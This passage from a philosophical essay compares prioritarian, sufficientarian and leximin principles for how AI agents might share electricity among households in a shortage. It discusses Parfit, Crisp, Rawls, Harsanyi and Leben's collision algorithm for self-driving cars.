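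The median answer fell from 83 for the step from 3 to 4 to 49 for the step from 9 to 10. Layard and Oparina fitted the isoelastic formula to the answers and estimated η at 0.48, close to the square-root rule. Their alternative calculations for the whole sample give values from 0.39 to 0.62. All of these values lead to Plan 2.

About 21% of respondents said the questions made no sense to them at all, and the estimate for this group is −0.10, which means slightly more weight for the better off. For those who said the questions made complete sense, it is 0.61. Layard and Oparina conclude that 0.48 may understate the public's concern for the worse off. That is plausible, but respondents who struggled with the questions tended to give every step the same importance, which is also how a convinced utilitarian would answer.

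The estimate of η also varies with respondents' own life satisfaction. It is between 0.48 and 0.57 for those who rated their satisfaction at 7 or lower, but 0.32 at 8, 0.24 at 9 and 0.14 at 10. Agents that took their value of η from the most satisfied respondents would choose Plan 1.

The results depend even more on how researchers ask the question. Layard and Oparina compare their results with a study that offered 300 UK adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction. If raising someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, the choices between gambles imply that raising someone from 8 to 10 is worth between about 2 and 13, whereas answers to the direct questions imply a value above 50. The gamble choices correspond to an η of roughly 1.8 to 3.3 in the isoelastic formula, and most values in that range lead to Plan 4. These choices may partly reflect caution about risk, so they are weaker evidence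 of how much people care about the worse off.

Estimates of η based on income range from 0.1 to 0.5 when people judge transfers from rich to poor, and from 1 to over 3 when they choose between whole societies. Agents should not apply these numbers to wellbeing, because if wellbeing is the square root of money, even a strict utilitarian would have an η of 0.5 for income.

### Risks that concern one person alone

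The most discussed objection to the Priority View comes from *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (Otsuka and Voorhoeve, 2009). Suppose a parent's only child, Cathy, has a 50% chance of developing Ben's disability. In the city, her wellbeing would be 39 with the disability and 60 without it, for an expected wellbeing of 49.5. In the suburb, it would be 30 with the disability and 70 without it, for an expected wellbeing of 50.

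Otsuka and Voorhoeve measure wellbeing so that the option with the higher expected wellbeing is the one Cathy would prefer if she thought calmly, knew the facts and considered only her own interests. So the suburb is better for Cathy, and the choice affects nobody else. But a prioritarian with an η of 0.5 chooses the city, where the average of the square roots is 7.00, compared with 6.92 for the suburb. This assumes the ex post version of the principle, which applies the weights to how Cathy ends up rather than to her prospects.

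If Cathy became disabled in the suburb and asked why her parent had moved there, the parent could answer that the move gave her the best prospects. The parent could not say this to Ben, because the suburb would only have made his healthier sister even better off. Otsuka (2012), in *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons*, argues that prioritarians overlook both this kind of justification and whether different people's claims compete. On this view, prioritarians treat one person's possible futures as if they were different people, a mistake much like the one Rawls attributed to utilitarians.

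Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, replied with an example about two strangers. Tom is equally likely to be at 10 or at 80. A helper who does not know which can arrange either to raise him to 20 if he is at 10, or to raise him to 91 if he is at 80. The second arrangement gives Tom a slightly higher expected level, 50.5 instead of 50, so Otsuka and Voorhoeve would favour it if they considered him in isolation.

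A second version of the case adds Ted, who is at 80 if Tom is at 10, and at 10 if Tom is at 80. The helper must make the same arrangement for both. Otsuka agrees that the helper should now benefit whoever is at 10. But Tom's possible outcomes and their probabilities are the same as before. If Tom ends up at 10 and gets no help, he has the same complaint whether or not Ted exists. Parfit saw no reason why that complaint should be justified only if Ted exists.

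This is a good reply to Otsuka and Voorhoeve, but a utilitarian can use the same reasoning against prioritarians. If the larger expected benefit is right for Tom alone, and Ted's presence changes nothing for Tom, then it is right for both of them. To resist this, prioritarians have to reject ex ante Pareto, Harsanyi's premise that a prospect is better if it is better for everyone. Parfit rejected it, arguing that an arrangement with worse prospects for everyone may still be certain to help whoever is worst off.

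Parfit also defended the prioritarian verdict about one person. He argued that people choosing for a stranger whose wishes they do not know can reasonably be more cautious than the stranger might be, but that if they can ask, they should usually respect the answer. Agmon and Hitchens develop this point, arguing that prioritarians can value autonomy as well as weighted wellbeing, and so can give weight to Cathy's preference for the suburb.

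Otsuka and Voorhoeve try to block this reply by supposing that the child is too young to have well-informed preferences. Agmon and Hitchens answer that her wellbeing numbers then cannot depend on what she wants or values. Those numbers would have to come from a list of things that are good for anyone, and many prioritarians reject that theory of wellbeing.

Parfit offered a test using two imagined worlds, neither of which contains any inequality. In one, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony. In the other, a billion people each suffer for one minute. The billion suffer slightly more in total, yet the fifteen people's world seems clearly worse. Prioritarians can explain why, but utilitarians and people who care only about equality and total wellbeing cannot.

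The objection gives AI agents a reason to limit where they apply the weights. Suppose an agent buys electricity for B alone. A fixed tariff would leave B at 16, and a variable one would leave B at 8 or 25 with equal probability, for an average of 16.5. With an η of 0.5, the agent would choose the fixed tariff. But if B understands the risk and wants the variable tariff, the agent should buy it. The four household plans, by contrast, involve no risk and set one household's interests against another's. Otsuka and Voorhoeve also favour the worse off in such cases, so their objection does not count against Plan 2.

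### Measuring absolute levels

The formula needs a meaningful zero of wellbeing because adding 10 to every household's level changes the choice from Plan 2 to Plan 1 when η is 0.5. Otsuka and Voorhoeve follow Adler in defining zero as the level of a life that is neither better nor worse for the person living it than never existing.

This definition gives the zero point a meaning, but some lives may fall below it. The square root of a negative number is not a real number, so the formula cannot rank outcomes that include such lives, even though a prioritarian most wants to protect the people living them.

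The survey estimate of η also depends on which point on the life-satisfaction scale counts as zero wellbeing. If that point is 0, the median answers of 83 for the step up from 3 and 49 for the step up from 9 alone imply an η of 0.48. If it is 2, the same two answers imply an η of 0.27, and the agents would choose Plan 1.

Prioritarians can avoid the problem by using a different formula, such as the sum of −e^(−β*w*), where β is a positive number that sets the strength of the priority. Adding the same amount to every level leaves the ranking unchanged, and the formula also works for negative levels. The drawback is that β depends on the size of the units, so rescaling wellbeing from 0–100 to 0–10 would require multiplying β by ten to keep the same ranking.

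Agents also need to know what period the levels of well-being cover. In an example of Parfit's, Ruth is suffering now and Jane is happy, but Ruth's life as a whole is better than Jane's. Some prioritarians would give priority to Jane because her life as a whole is worse. Others would give it to Ruth because she is worse off now, and others would weigh both facts. An agent that has only tonight's meter readings and medical alerts in effect gives priority to whoever is worse off tonight.

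### Whether the choice of η is arbitrary

Parfit conceded that the Priority View does not determine how much priority the worse off should get, and said that people must use their judgement. Critics find this unsatisfying because the utilitarian principle and leximin do not require choosing a weight.

However, utilitarianism and leximin also take positions on how much priority to give the worse off. Utilitarianism gives them none, and leximin gives the worst off absolute priority. Both positions need a defence, and simplicity is only a weak one. Someone who thinks that A's loss of 4 matters more than C's loss of 8, but that A's loss of 1 matters less than C's loss of 18, has to decide how much extra weight to give A, short of absolute priority.

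The exact value of η often doesn't affect which plan is best. Plan 2 is best for every η from about 0.33 to 1.94, so people who disagree about whether η should be 0.5 or 1.5 can still agree on what the agents should do. Agents can calculate the values of η at which their choice would change, and refer the decision to a person only if reasonable values lie on both sides of such a threshold.

The value of η can determine who bears the loss. C ends up at 60 if η is 0.3, at 52 if it is 1 and at 34 if it is 2. An operator who chose η after seeing the plans could use it to protect a favoured household while appearing to follow a principle. Operators should therefore set η, and any rule for varying it with conditions, before they know which households stand to gain.

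## The sufficientarian principle of keeping people above a threshold

Sufficientarians judge a distribution by whether people have enough. Suppose a household has enough at a wellbeing of 15. Before the shortage, B and C have enough and A does not. No plan lifts A to 15, and sufficientarians disagree about what the agents should do when they cannot give everyone enough. Some want as many households as possible to have enough, so they choose Plan 3, which lowers A to 2. Others want households to fall short by as little as possible, so they choose Plan 4, which spares A any loss.

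### Why having enough might matter

Harry Frankfurt's *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) is the best-known statement of the view. He argued that if everyone had enough, it would not matter morally that some had more than others. He thought that comparing their incomes with other people's distracts people from working out what they need for the life they care about. For Frankfurt, people have enough money when they are, or could reasonably be, content with no more than they have.

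In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of a resource to live, but there are only forty units. Equal shares of four would kill all ten, while unequal shares could save eight. This counts against insisting on equal shares, but utilitarian, prioritarian and leximin agents would also save the eight, because four units do nobody any good. Knight's *Enough Is Too Much* gives a similar example of someone who needs 100 pills to be free of severe pain, and points out that any credible theory would treat that number as important. Sufficientarianism is a rival to the other principles only if the threshold matters in its own right, not just because life gets much worse below it.

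*Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (Crisp, 2003) describes a case in which prioritarians still let many small benefits outweigh a few large ones. Ten people are at a wellbeing of 1, and 15,000 are at 98. A benefactor can either raise each of the ten by 50 units or give each of the 15,000 a very good chocolate, worth one unit. Crisp lets the moral weight of a unit fall steadily from 100 near the bottom of the scale to 1 at the top. The gains then total 37,750 for the ten and 45,000 for the 15,000, so this weighting favours giving the chocolates.

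A prioritarian could avoid this by giving less weight to numbers when the beneficiaries are well off. Crisp replies with the Beverly Hills case, in which the benefactor can give fine wine to either ten people at 80 or 10,000 people at 90, with each recipient gaining two units. The adjusted rule could favour the ten, which Crisp finds absurd. He concludes that once people are doing this well, being worse off than someone else gives them no special claim.

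Crisp explains why priority stops by imagining an impartial spectator, a device he takes from Adam Smith, who feels compassion for the badly off. Compassion is a response to a lack, so it ends when a person has enough. Crisp therefore gives people below the threshold absolute priority over people above it, except where the benefit is trivial. He applies the prioritarian principle among those below the threshold and gives nobody priority among those above it.

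*The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (Shields 2012) defends the weaker claim that there are weighty reasons to secure enough for people, and that the reasons for benefiting them further change once they have enough. *Reply to Critics* (Shields 2017) describes two ways this shift can happen. First, a reason can stop applying once it is satisfied, as the reason to provide someone with the social conditions for forming beliefs freely does once they have those conditions. Second, one reason can come to outweigh another. A parent's interest in raising their own child can outweigh the child's interest in a slightly better home elsewhere, but not in a far better one, so there is a point at which a parent is good enough.

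The second route works only if the reasons conflict. If two reasons favour helping the same person and one fades gradually, their combined weight also fades gradually, so there is no threshold.

### Counting heads or adding up shortfalls

With the threshold at 15, the two main versions of the principle score the plans as follows.

| | Households with enough | A's shortfall | B's shortfall | Total shortfall |
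|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Plan 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Plan 3 | 2 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Plan 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The headcount version picks Plan 3, which has the largest total shortfall. Shields lists Frankfurt among its advocates. The philosopher Dale Dorsey also defends it, holding that an outcome with more people at the basic minimum is better whatever the arrangements above and below it. Compared with Plan 1, Plan 3 takes three units from A to give B two, and those two units carry B across the threshold. Critics call this inverted priority, since it favours someone nearly at the threshold over someone far below it. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, notes that such a rule might even benefit someone well above the threshold instead of prolonging a dying patient's life by a minute, if the patient could not reach the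 threshold anyway.

The shortfall version picks Plan 4. It counts every unit lost below the line equally, whoever loses it, so taking one more unit from A to spare B one would not change the score. In *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, Benbaji defends a reading on which the worse off of two people below the line has no priority in itself. Crisp disagrees and gives A extra weight. His principle also picks Plan 4, unless the one-unit difference for A between Plans 2 and 4 is trivial. If it is, A has no priority in that comparison, and Plan 2 wins because it saves C 18 units.

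Neither version counts a loss that leaves the person at 15 or more. If the agents had to choose between taking nothing from C and taking 45, with A and B unaffected, the two options would rank equally under both versions.

Sufficientarians therefore need a second rule for losses above the line. Knight notes that Frankfurt's doctrine allows one, so long as it ranks after sufficiency. Crisp suggests maximising total wellbeing there. Shields thinks some distributive principle applies above the line but does not commit to one.

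### What counting heads assumes

Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, work out what someone has to accept in order to rank outcomes purely by headcount. They prove that a ranking is a headcount if and only if it meets four conditions:

- It compares every pair of outcomes, and its comparisons never run in a circle.
- It is anonymous, so swapping two people's positions makes no difference.
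- It is separable, so anyone who fares the same in two outcomes has no effect on which is better.
- It satisfies "sufficientarian judgment". Suppose everyone starts in the same position, and a change to Alice's position makes society worse. Then no change to Bob's position can make up for any part of the loss.

The proof relies on a conflict between the last two conditions. Suppose that moving someone from 5 to 10 improves society, and that moving them from 10 to 15 improves it again. Alice and Bob are both at 10, and Alice falls to 5. By sufficientarian judgment, raising Bob to 15 now does no good. But by separability, it is still an improvement, because it would have been one when Alice was at 10. The ranking can therefore have at most two grades of position, enough and not enough. Given anonymity, societies can then be compared only by how many people are in the upper grade.

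None of the four conditions mentions a threshold, so the result is more interesting than a restatement of the rule. But the conditions do not determine where the threshold lies, and they even allow a ranking in which everyone always has enough and all outcomes tie.

Chambers and Ye present sufficientarian judgment as a form of absolute priority for the worst off, so it is odd that it leads to Plan 3. It does so because the condition protects Alice only against falling from having enough to not having enough. A is already below the threshold, so a further fall from 5 to 2 does not count as making society worse. Anyone who thinks it does make society worse has to give up one of the conditions, and sufficientarian judgment is the obvious one to drop.

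A weaker version of that condition allows a gain for Bob to make up for part of Alice's loss, but never all of it. Leximin meets this weaker condition, and Chambers and Ye prove that, for two people, only leximin-type rankings meet it along with the other three conditions. For three people, they find an exception, in which gains to two people together outweigh one person's loss.

Headcount is leximin applied to a scale with only two grades. But Chambers and Ye acknowledge that this is not very informative about headcount, because the utilitarian total gives the same ranking on such a scale.

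### Casal's objections and the cost of absolute priority

In *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007), Paula Casal distinguishes two claims that sufficientarians often conflate. The positive thesis is that living above some threshold is important. The negative thesis is that certain other distributive requirements, such as equality and priority, are irrelevant, at least once people have enough. Casal accepts a role for the positive thesis but argues against the negative one. According to Farrelly's *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007), she concludes that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but cannot replace them.

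Her main complaint is that once everyone has enough, the negative thesis gives no reason to object when some people are far better off because of the family they were born into or because others faced discrimination.

The complaint applies to losses too. Suppose B were at 30 and C at 60, and the agents had to take either 9 units from B or 10 from C. Both would still have enough either way, so an agent that maximised the total above the threshold would take the 9 from B. This is harder to accept than the Beverly Hills case, perhaps because a household at 30 is not obviously doing well. Crisp could answer that the threshold should be higher than 15.

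With a higher threshold, though, giving absolute priority to people below it can mean forgoing more benefits to people above it. In Crisp's own example, the threshold is 25, and raising one person from 22 to 24 takes precedence over raising any number of others from 26 to 100. Crisp accepts this because he thinks there is something special to be said for helping a person who still attracts compassion.

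In *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, Widerquist (2010) applies this to a whole society. Rare diseases and hard-to-prevent accidents will always push some people below the line. If their claims always come first, society must spend its entire surplus on harder and harder cases, until nobody has anything above the sufficient level. In the shortage, agents following the shortfall version would take up to 45 units from C to save A from losing one.

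Knight argues that this is the objection sufficientarians should worry about most. They can avoid inverted priority by aiming to bring people as close to the threshold as possible, and they can avoid indifference by applying another principle above it. Neither change helps C, because claims below the threshold still all rank ahead of claims above it. Shields also rejects that ranking and doubts that there is any disadvantage, however tiny, whose relief matters more than every other benefit.

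### Where to put the threshold

Sufficientarians have proposed several levels for the threshold. Frankfurt sets it at contentment. Axelsen and Nielsen (2015), in *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*, set it at freedom from pressure that prevents people from succeeding in the central areas of life. Crisp rejects basic needs as too low, because a poor group living among the very rich would still attract compassion even if its basic needs were met. He tentatively suggests that eighty years of high-quality life is enough for any being.

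Applying the threshold to any being has awkward consequences. Crisp imagines a contented dog with a wellbeing level of 3, a thousand humans in considerable pain at 6, and a threshold of 5. Absolute priority for those below the threshold then favours giving the dog better biscuits over pain relief that would lift all the humans to 20. Crisp is willing to entertain this result, though he mentions the alternative of measuring how well each being does by a standard suited to it. AI agents would raise the same difficulty if they had wellbeing but could never have much of it.

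The choice of threshold has a large effect on the household case.

| Threshold | Headcount version | Shortfall version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Plan 4 | Plan 4 |
| 12 | All four tie | Plan 4 |
| 15 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 |
| 20 | All four tie | Plan 4 |
| 40 | Plans 1, 2 and 3 tie | Plan 2 |
| 60 | Plans 1 and 3 tie | Plan 1 |

Under the headcount version, the chosen plan changes erratically as the threshold moves, and raising the threshold from 10 to 15 takes A from the best of its four outcomes to the worst. The shortfall version is steadier, picking Plan 4 for any threshold from just above 9 to just below 35, then Plan 2 up to 56, and then Plan 1. Once the threshold is above everyone's wellbeing, minimising the total shortfall is the same as maximising total wellbeing, so the rule becomes utilitarian.

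Headcount is just as sensitive to small changes in a household's level. B ends at 14 under Plan 1. If B ended at 15 instead, Plans 1 and 3 would tie on headcount, and Plan 1 would rank higher on total wellbeing. A difference of one unit for B, which could easily be a measurement error, therefore determines whether A ends at 5 or at 2. The shortfall score doesn't jump in this way, although B's fall from 16 to 15 adds nothing to it and the next unit lost counts in full.

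An agent that is unsure where the threshold lies could use the expected number of people who reach a random threshold, a measure Chambers and Ye suggest studying. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 60, a household at level *w* has enough with probability *w*/60. The expected headcount is then total wellbeing divided by 60, so the rule becomes utilitarian and the agents choose Plan 1. If low thresholds are likelier than high ones, the rule becomes prioritarian. With a probability of √(*w*/60), for example, it ranks the plans by the sum of the square roots of households' wellbeing levels and picks Plan 2.

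### Several thresholds, or extra weight below one

Some sufficientarians, including Benbaji and Robert Huseby, use more than one threshold. If the agents add a survival line at 5 and give it precedence over the line at 15, they rule out Plan 3, because only that plan puts a household below 5. The other three plans tie at both lines, so the agents choose Plan 1, which has the highest total wellbeing of the three.

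A second threshold avoids the worst result of counting how many people are above a single one, but each added threshold needs its own defence. Cholewa, in *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, proposes one fixed threshold and one that depends on relative fairness, which would also answer part of Casal's objection. As agents added more thresholds, the rule would approach leximin if they always gave priority to the lowest, or the utilitarian total if the thresholds were evenly spaced and counted equally.

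The other way out is to give losses below the line extra weight without absolute priority, which Knight calls weighted sufficientarianism. Let a unit lost below 15 count *k* times as much as a unit lost above it. The weighted losses are

- Plan 1: 6*k* + 1
- Plan 2: 2*k* + 9
- Plan 3: 8*k*
- Plan 4: *k* + 27

The agents choose Plan 1 if *k* is below 2, Plan 2 if it is between 2 and 18, and Plan 4 if it is above 18. These switching points stay the same for any threshold from 10 to 34, because A is always below the threshold and C above it. So the exact threshold matters much less here in the weighted version.

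The weighted view also looks a lot like prioritarianism, except that the weight drops in a single step at the threshold instead of falling gradually. Knight thinks the view is promising but points out that its defenders, unlike prioritarians, need to specify a threshold as well as a weight, and to give a reason why the weight should drop there.

Timmer answers the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that other theories also give some benefits priority over others. Rawls, for instance, puts basic liberties ahead of equal opportunity, and equal opportunity ahead of the distribution of resources. But Rawls's categories are at least different kinds of goods, whereas 14 and 15 are neighbouring amounts of the same good.

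### When agents have a natural threshold

The case for a threshold is clearest when survival is at stake. An oxygen machine stops below a certain voltage, and its user may die. Accurate wellbeing numbers would already reflect this, but agents that have only meter readings can use a resource threshold instead. An agent that knows the machine's minimum voltage can protect the user without knowing how A's life compares with C's.

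Chambers and Ye define their rule directly on what people consume, which suits this situation. They also consider the condition that more of one good cannot make up for a harmful lack of another. Together with some technical assumptions, this condition gives each good its own minimum. They think this is reasonable for food and clean water but not for broccoli and cauliflower. For the households, separate minimums would fit power for medical equipment and power for heating, since extra heating cannot replace the oxygen that medical equipment supplies.

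A threshold can also come from an agreement. If a supplier has promised every household a minimum service, the agents do not need a theory of the good life to set the threshold, and the promise is itself a reason to respect it. They still need to know what to do when they cannot keep the promise to everyone.

Many service targets count how many cases meet a threshold and ignore how far the others fall short. Suppose an operator tells software to answer 95% of requests within one second. Once a request has missed the limit, making it wait another hour does not affect whether the software meets the target, so the target gives no reason to answer that request before any that can still be answered in time. Penalising the total delay beyond one second would provide a reason.

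A rule that guarantees every household a floor and then maximises the average also fails to select a plan when no plan can meet the guarantee. With a floor of 5, the rule excludes Plan 3 and selects Plan 1. With a floor of 15, no plan qualifies, and the operator has to decide whether a household already below the floor should lose more so that another can stay above it.

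## The leximin principle of protecting the worst-off first

Leximin agents carry out Plan 4 because it leaves the worst-off household at 10, and no other plan leaves its worst-off household above 9. Compared with Plan 2, A loses one unit less of wellbeing and C loses 18 more.

The simpler rule, maximin, takes two steps. The agents find the lowest level of wellbeing under each plan, which is 5, 9, 2 and 10 for Plans 1 to 4, and choose the plan where that level is highest. Leximin adds a way of breaking ties:

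1. Sort each plan's levels from lowest to highest.
2. Compare the lowest levels. If they differ, choose the plan with the higher one.
3. If they are equal, set one copy aside from each list and compare the next-lowest levels.
4. Repeat until the lists differ. If they never do, the plans are equally good.

Suppose another plan left A at 10, B at 11 and C at 60. Maximin ranks it equal to Plan 4, because the lowest level is 10 in both. Leximin ranks Plan 4 higher, because its second-lowest level is 14 instead of 11. Under leximin, the agents would take 26 more units from C so that B loses three fewer, although B is not the worst-off household.

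Leximin gives an attractive answer when many small losses compete with one grave loss. The agents keep A's heating on however many other homes must dim their lights, and they would rescue Scanlon's Jones however many people were watching the match. But they protect A and Jones because of how badly off the two would end up, regardless of how much each would lose. Leximin agents would therefore also cut off the heating in 20,000 homes to spare A a loss of a thousandth of a unit, provided those homes all remained better off than A.

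### Rawls's argument for maximin

Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society in the "original position", an imagined situation where a veil of ignorance hides their own class, talents and beliefs. He argued that they would reason by maximin and choose the principles that make the worst position as good as possible.

He did not recommend maximin for every risk. Harsanyi pointed out that someone who always followed it could never cross a street, since the worst that can happen is death. Rawls thought the rule made sense only when three things were true:

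- The choosers have no sound basis for estimating probabilities.
- They care little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin secures.
- The other options could leave them in a position they could hardly accept.

Someone choosing principles for a whole society could end up enslaved or destitute under the wrong ones. The choice is also final, so nobody should agree to terms they might be unable to live with.

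These reasons support choosing Plan 4 over some plans much more strongly than over others. Someone who might turn out to be any of the three households has good reason to fear Plan 3, which could leave them at 2. Plan 2 could leave them only slightly worse off, at 9 instead of 10. To reject it on Rawls's grounds, they would have to find 9 barely acceptable and care little whether the best-off household was at 52 or 34.

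### The dispute over probabilities

Harsanyi held that people behind the veil of ignorance should act as if they had an equal chance of being anyone, which led him to the utilitarian principle. In *Ethics for Robots* (2019), the philosopher Derek Leben compares two ways of distributing a good among six people. One gives each person 10 units, and the other gives one person 120 and the rest nothing. A self-interested chooser with an equal chance of being any of the six would take the unequal option, because it gives 20 units on average rather than 10. Maximin favours the equal option.

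Leben agrees with Harsanyi that the gamble is rational for anyone who knows these numbers. But Rawls's veil is "thick" and hides how many people are in each position. The choosers know that somebody would get nothing, but not whether this would be five people or five million. They have no probabilities to average, so they choose the safe option. Their ignorance rules out Harsanyi's calculation, but it doesn't show that they should assume the worst, because for all they know, five million people would get 120 and only one would get nothing.

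In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) gives a better reason for the choosers' ignorance. The size of each social class depends on which principles the choosers adopt. To predict the classes that would result from maximising average utility, they would need to know what wages would draw enough people into firefighting or medicine. Those wages depend on how each person values leisure, and even how prone people are to envy. Weithman cannot prove that such facts are unknowable, but it is hard to see how anyone could know them in advance.

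Agents managing the shortage know that there is one household at each level under every plan, so an important part of Rawls's case for maximin does not apply to them.

Rawls intended a narrower use. His difference principle holds that social and economic inequalities should benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. It applies to society's main political and economic institutions, which he called the "basic structure", and it concerns shares of primary goods rather than wellbeing. In 1974 he wrote that maximin was not meant for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients.

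Harsanyi gave the example of two patients with pneumonia and only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. A doctor following the difference principle would treat the patient with cancer, which Harsanyi thought plainly wrong. He also found it odd that basic moral principles should change with the scale of the decision. But this isn't so odd if the principle is about institutions, which shape people's whole lives. Favouring the worst-off in each separate decision need not help those who are worst off overall.

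### Weights that depend on rank

Buchak's position lies between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. The choosers have an equal chance of being anyone, but they may be cautious. Each of them is certain to do at least as well as the worst-off household, has a 2/3 chance of doing at least as well as the middle one, and has a 1/3 chance of being the best-off. A risk function, *r*, sets how much those chances count, and the value of a plan is

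lowest level + *r*(2/3) × (middle − lowest) + *r*(1/3) × (highest − middle)

If *r* leaves the chances unchanged, this is the ordinary average, and the agents choose Plan 1. Buchak's example of a cautious function squares the chances, which gives the lowest, middle and highest levels weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9.

| | Value with squared chances |
|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 14.1 |
| Plan 2 | 15.4 |
| Plan 3 | 13.1 |
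| Plan 4 | 14.0 |

The agents choose Plan 2. If they cubed the chances instead, the weights would be in the ratio 19 to 7 to 1, just enough to make them choose Plan 4. With the most extreme function, which gives no weight to any chance below certainty, they would follow maximin.

This rule, rank-weighted utilitarianism, resembles the prioritarian principle, but its weights depend on a household's rank rather than its absolute level. A household that neither option affects can therefore change the decision, which it can't do under the prioritarian principle. Suppose the agents can leave household D at 20 and E at 25, or D at 18 and E at 30. With squared chances, they choose the first option if a third household is at 10 and the second if it is at 100.

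To set the level of caution, Buchak says that when we decide for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. This leaves as much to judgement as choosing η does, since C ends at 34 or 52 depending on whether cubing the chances is still reasonable.

Weithman objects that Buchak's choosers need the information about class sizes that Rawls denies them. Buchak replies by imagining a law of human behaviour under which a certain set of institutions always puts 60% of people in the upper class and 20% in each of two others. She sees no reason to hide this law from the choosers, because knowing it would not tempt anyone to favour their own group. Weithman answers that any such law would hold only under particular cultural, economic and technological conditions. He argues that a society's fundamental principles should not rest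 on those conditions, so the original position has to express more than impartiality.

That is a reasonable objection to using Buchak's rule for the basic structure. Weithman allows that the rule may suit other distributive questions, and the shortage looks like one of them.

### The argument from equity

Economists have also defended leximin without using a veil of ignorance. In 1973 Sen proposed that if one person is worse off than another at every level of income, as a disabled person may be, a fair division should give the worse-off person more income. Leximin meets this requirement. When Andrea and Bob share one unit of wealth, it gives Bob two thirds, which makes them equally well off.

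Peter Hammond's *Equity, Arrow's Conditions, and Rawls' Difference Principle* (1976) used a more general condition that economists now call Hammond equity. Suppose two options affect only two parties, each option is better for one of them, and the same party is worse off under both. Under this condition, the option that favours the worse-off party is at least as good as the other.

Plans 2 and 4 fit this description. Under both, B is at 14 and A is worse off than C. A does better under Plan 4 and C does better under Plan 2, so Plan 4 is at least as good as Plan 2, however much A gains or C loses.

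Any consistent ranking that meets Hammond equity, anonymity and the strong Pareto condition must be leximin. Hammond equity covers conflicts between two parties, but applying it repeatedly can settle conflicts among thousands. Suppose A is at 9 and a thousand other households are at 60. By Hammond equity, lowering one of them to 11 and raising A by a thousandth of a unit makes things no worse. After the agents have done this with all thousand households, A is at 10 and the others are at 11, so the others have lost 49,000 units in total for A to gain one.

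Anyone who rejects that outcome has to reject one of the steps, and even the first step takes 49 units from one household to give A a thousandth of a unit. With these numbers, Hammond equity is about as hard to accept as leximin itself, although it sounds mild when stated in words.

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers gave a different argument in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977). Suppose the agents can tell who is better off than whom, but not by how much. In comparing Plans 2 and 4, they know only that A is worse off than C under both plans and that each is better off under a different plan. They would know the same if A stood to gain 18 units and C to lose one. So they must decide both cases the same way, and in such conflicts they must either always favor the worse-off party or always favor the better-off party.

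If the ranking must also meet anonymity, the strong Pareto condition and separability, the only rules left are leximin and its mirror image, which puts the best-off party first. Even a minimal concern for equity rules out the mirror image. This is a good argument for leximin when agents have only a rough order of need, such as the categories a hospital uses in triage. But agents who have the household table also know how large the losses are, and the argument gives them no reason to ignore that information.

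### Leben's collision algorithm

The best-developed proposal for building maximin into a machine is for self-driving cars. *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Leben, 2017) proposes that a car estimate each person's probability of survival under each possible action, then apply maximin to those probabilities.

*How to Build a Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through a case in which four pedestrians stumble into the road in front of a car with one passenger. The car can either brake and stay on course, hitting the pedestrians, or swerve into a wall.

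| | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance | Lowest chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 99% | 5% | 5% | 3.81 |
| Swerve | 1% | 99% | 1% | 1.03 |

Leben's car brakes because braking gives the worst-off person a 5% chance of survival, while swerving gives only 1%. A utilitarian car would swerve and save almost three more lives on average. Leben's car would also swerve if the two percentages were reversed, so nearly three expected deaths depend on a difference of four percentage points in an estimate made moments before a crash.

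Leben's 2017 algorithm for self-driving cars broke ties by setting aside every copy of the lowest chance of survival and comparing the rest. If everyone the car hit had a 1% chance of survival and everyone it missed had a 99% chance, only the 99% chances would remain for either choice, so the car would choose at random between hitting four people and hitting one. Leben dropped this rule in *Ethics for Robots* because it can violate the strong Pareto condition. For example, it ranks (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2) equally, although the first is better for one person and worse for no one.

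He replaced it with leximin, which sets aside one copy of the lowest survival chance at a time. The next-lowest chance is then 1% if the car brakes and 99% if it swerves, so the car swerves. The number of people at risk now matters, but only when the lowest chances are exactly equal. If each pedestrian's chance of survival rose from 1% to 1.1%, the car would brake and hit all four.

### Keeling's critique and Leben's defence

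Keeling (2017) argues in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* that there is reason to reject Leben's answer. One of his arguments uses the Archimedean property, a standard condition on rational preferences. Suppose someone would rather break a leg than die, and would rather escape unhurt than break a leg. The condition implies that they would accept some tiny chance of death, with escaping unhurt as the only other outcome, rather than a certain broken leg. Maximin forbids this however small the chance is, so self-interested people who meet the condition would not reason by maximin.

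Leben's defence is the thick veil, which leaves the choosers without probabilities. In the collision, someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people would have a 24% chance of surviving if the car brakes and a 79% chance if it swerves. Self-interest clearly favours swerving unless the veil hides the number of pedestrians, which the car has already counted.

Leben argues that people cooperate better when they don't know the numbers. If they knew that only one person in fifty was paralysed, they could treat paralysis as a 2% risk to themselves. If they had no idea of the chances, their interests would coincide fully with those of disabled people. This is a reason for general rules to protect minorities, but it doesn't obviously extend to a collision where ignoring numbers means hitting four people instead of one.

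Keeling also points out that while survival is a primary good, a probability of survival may not be. Leben's choosers pick between gambles instead of dividing up goods as Rawls's do. This affects the verdict because the people the car hits will probably die, so the worst-off person will probably be dead whichever way it goes. Leximin applied to those likely outcomes would favour one death over four.

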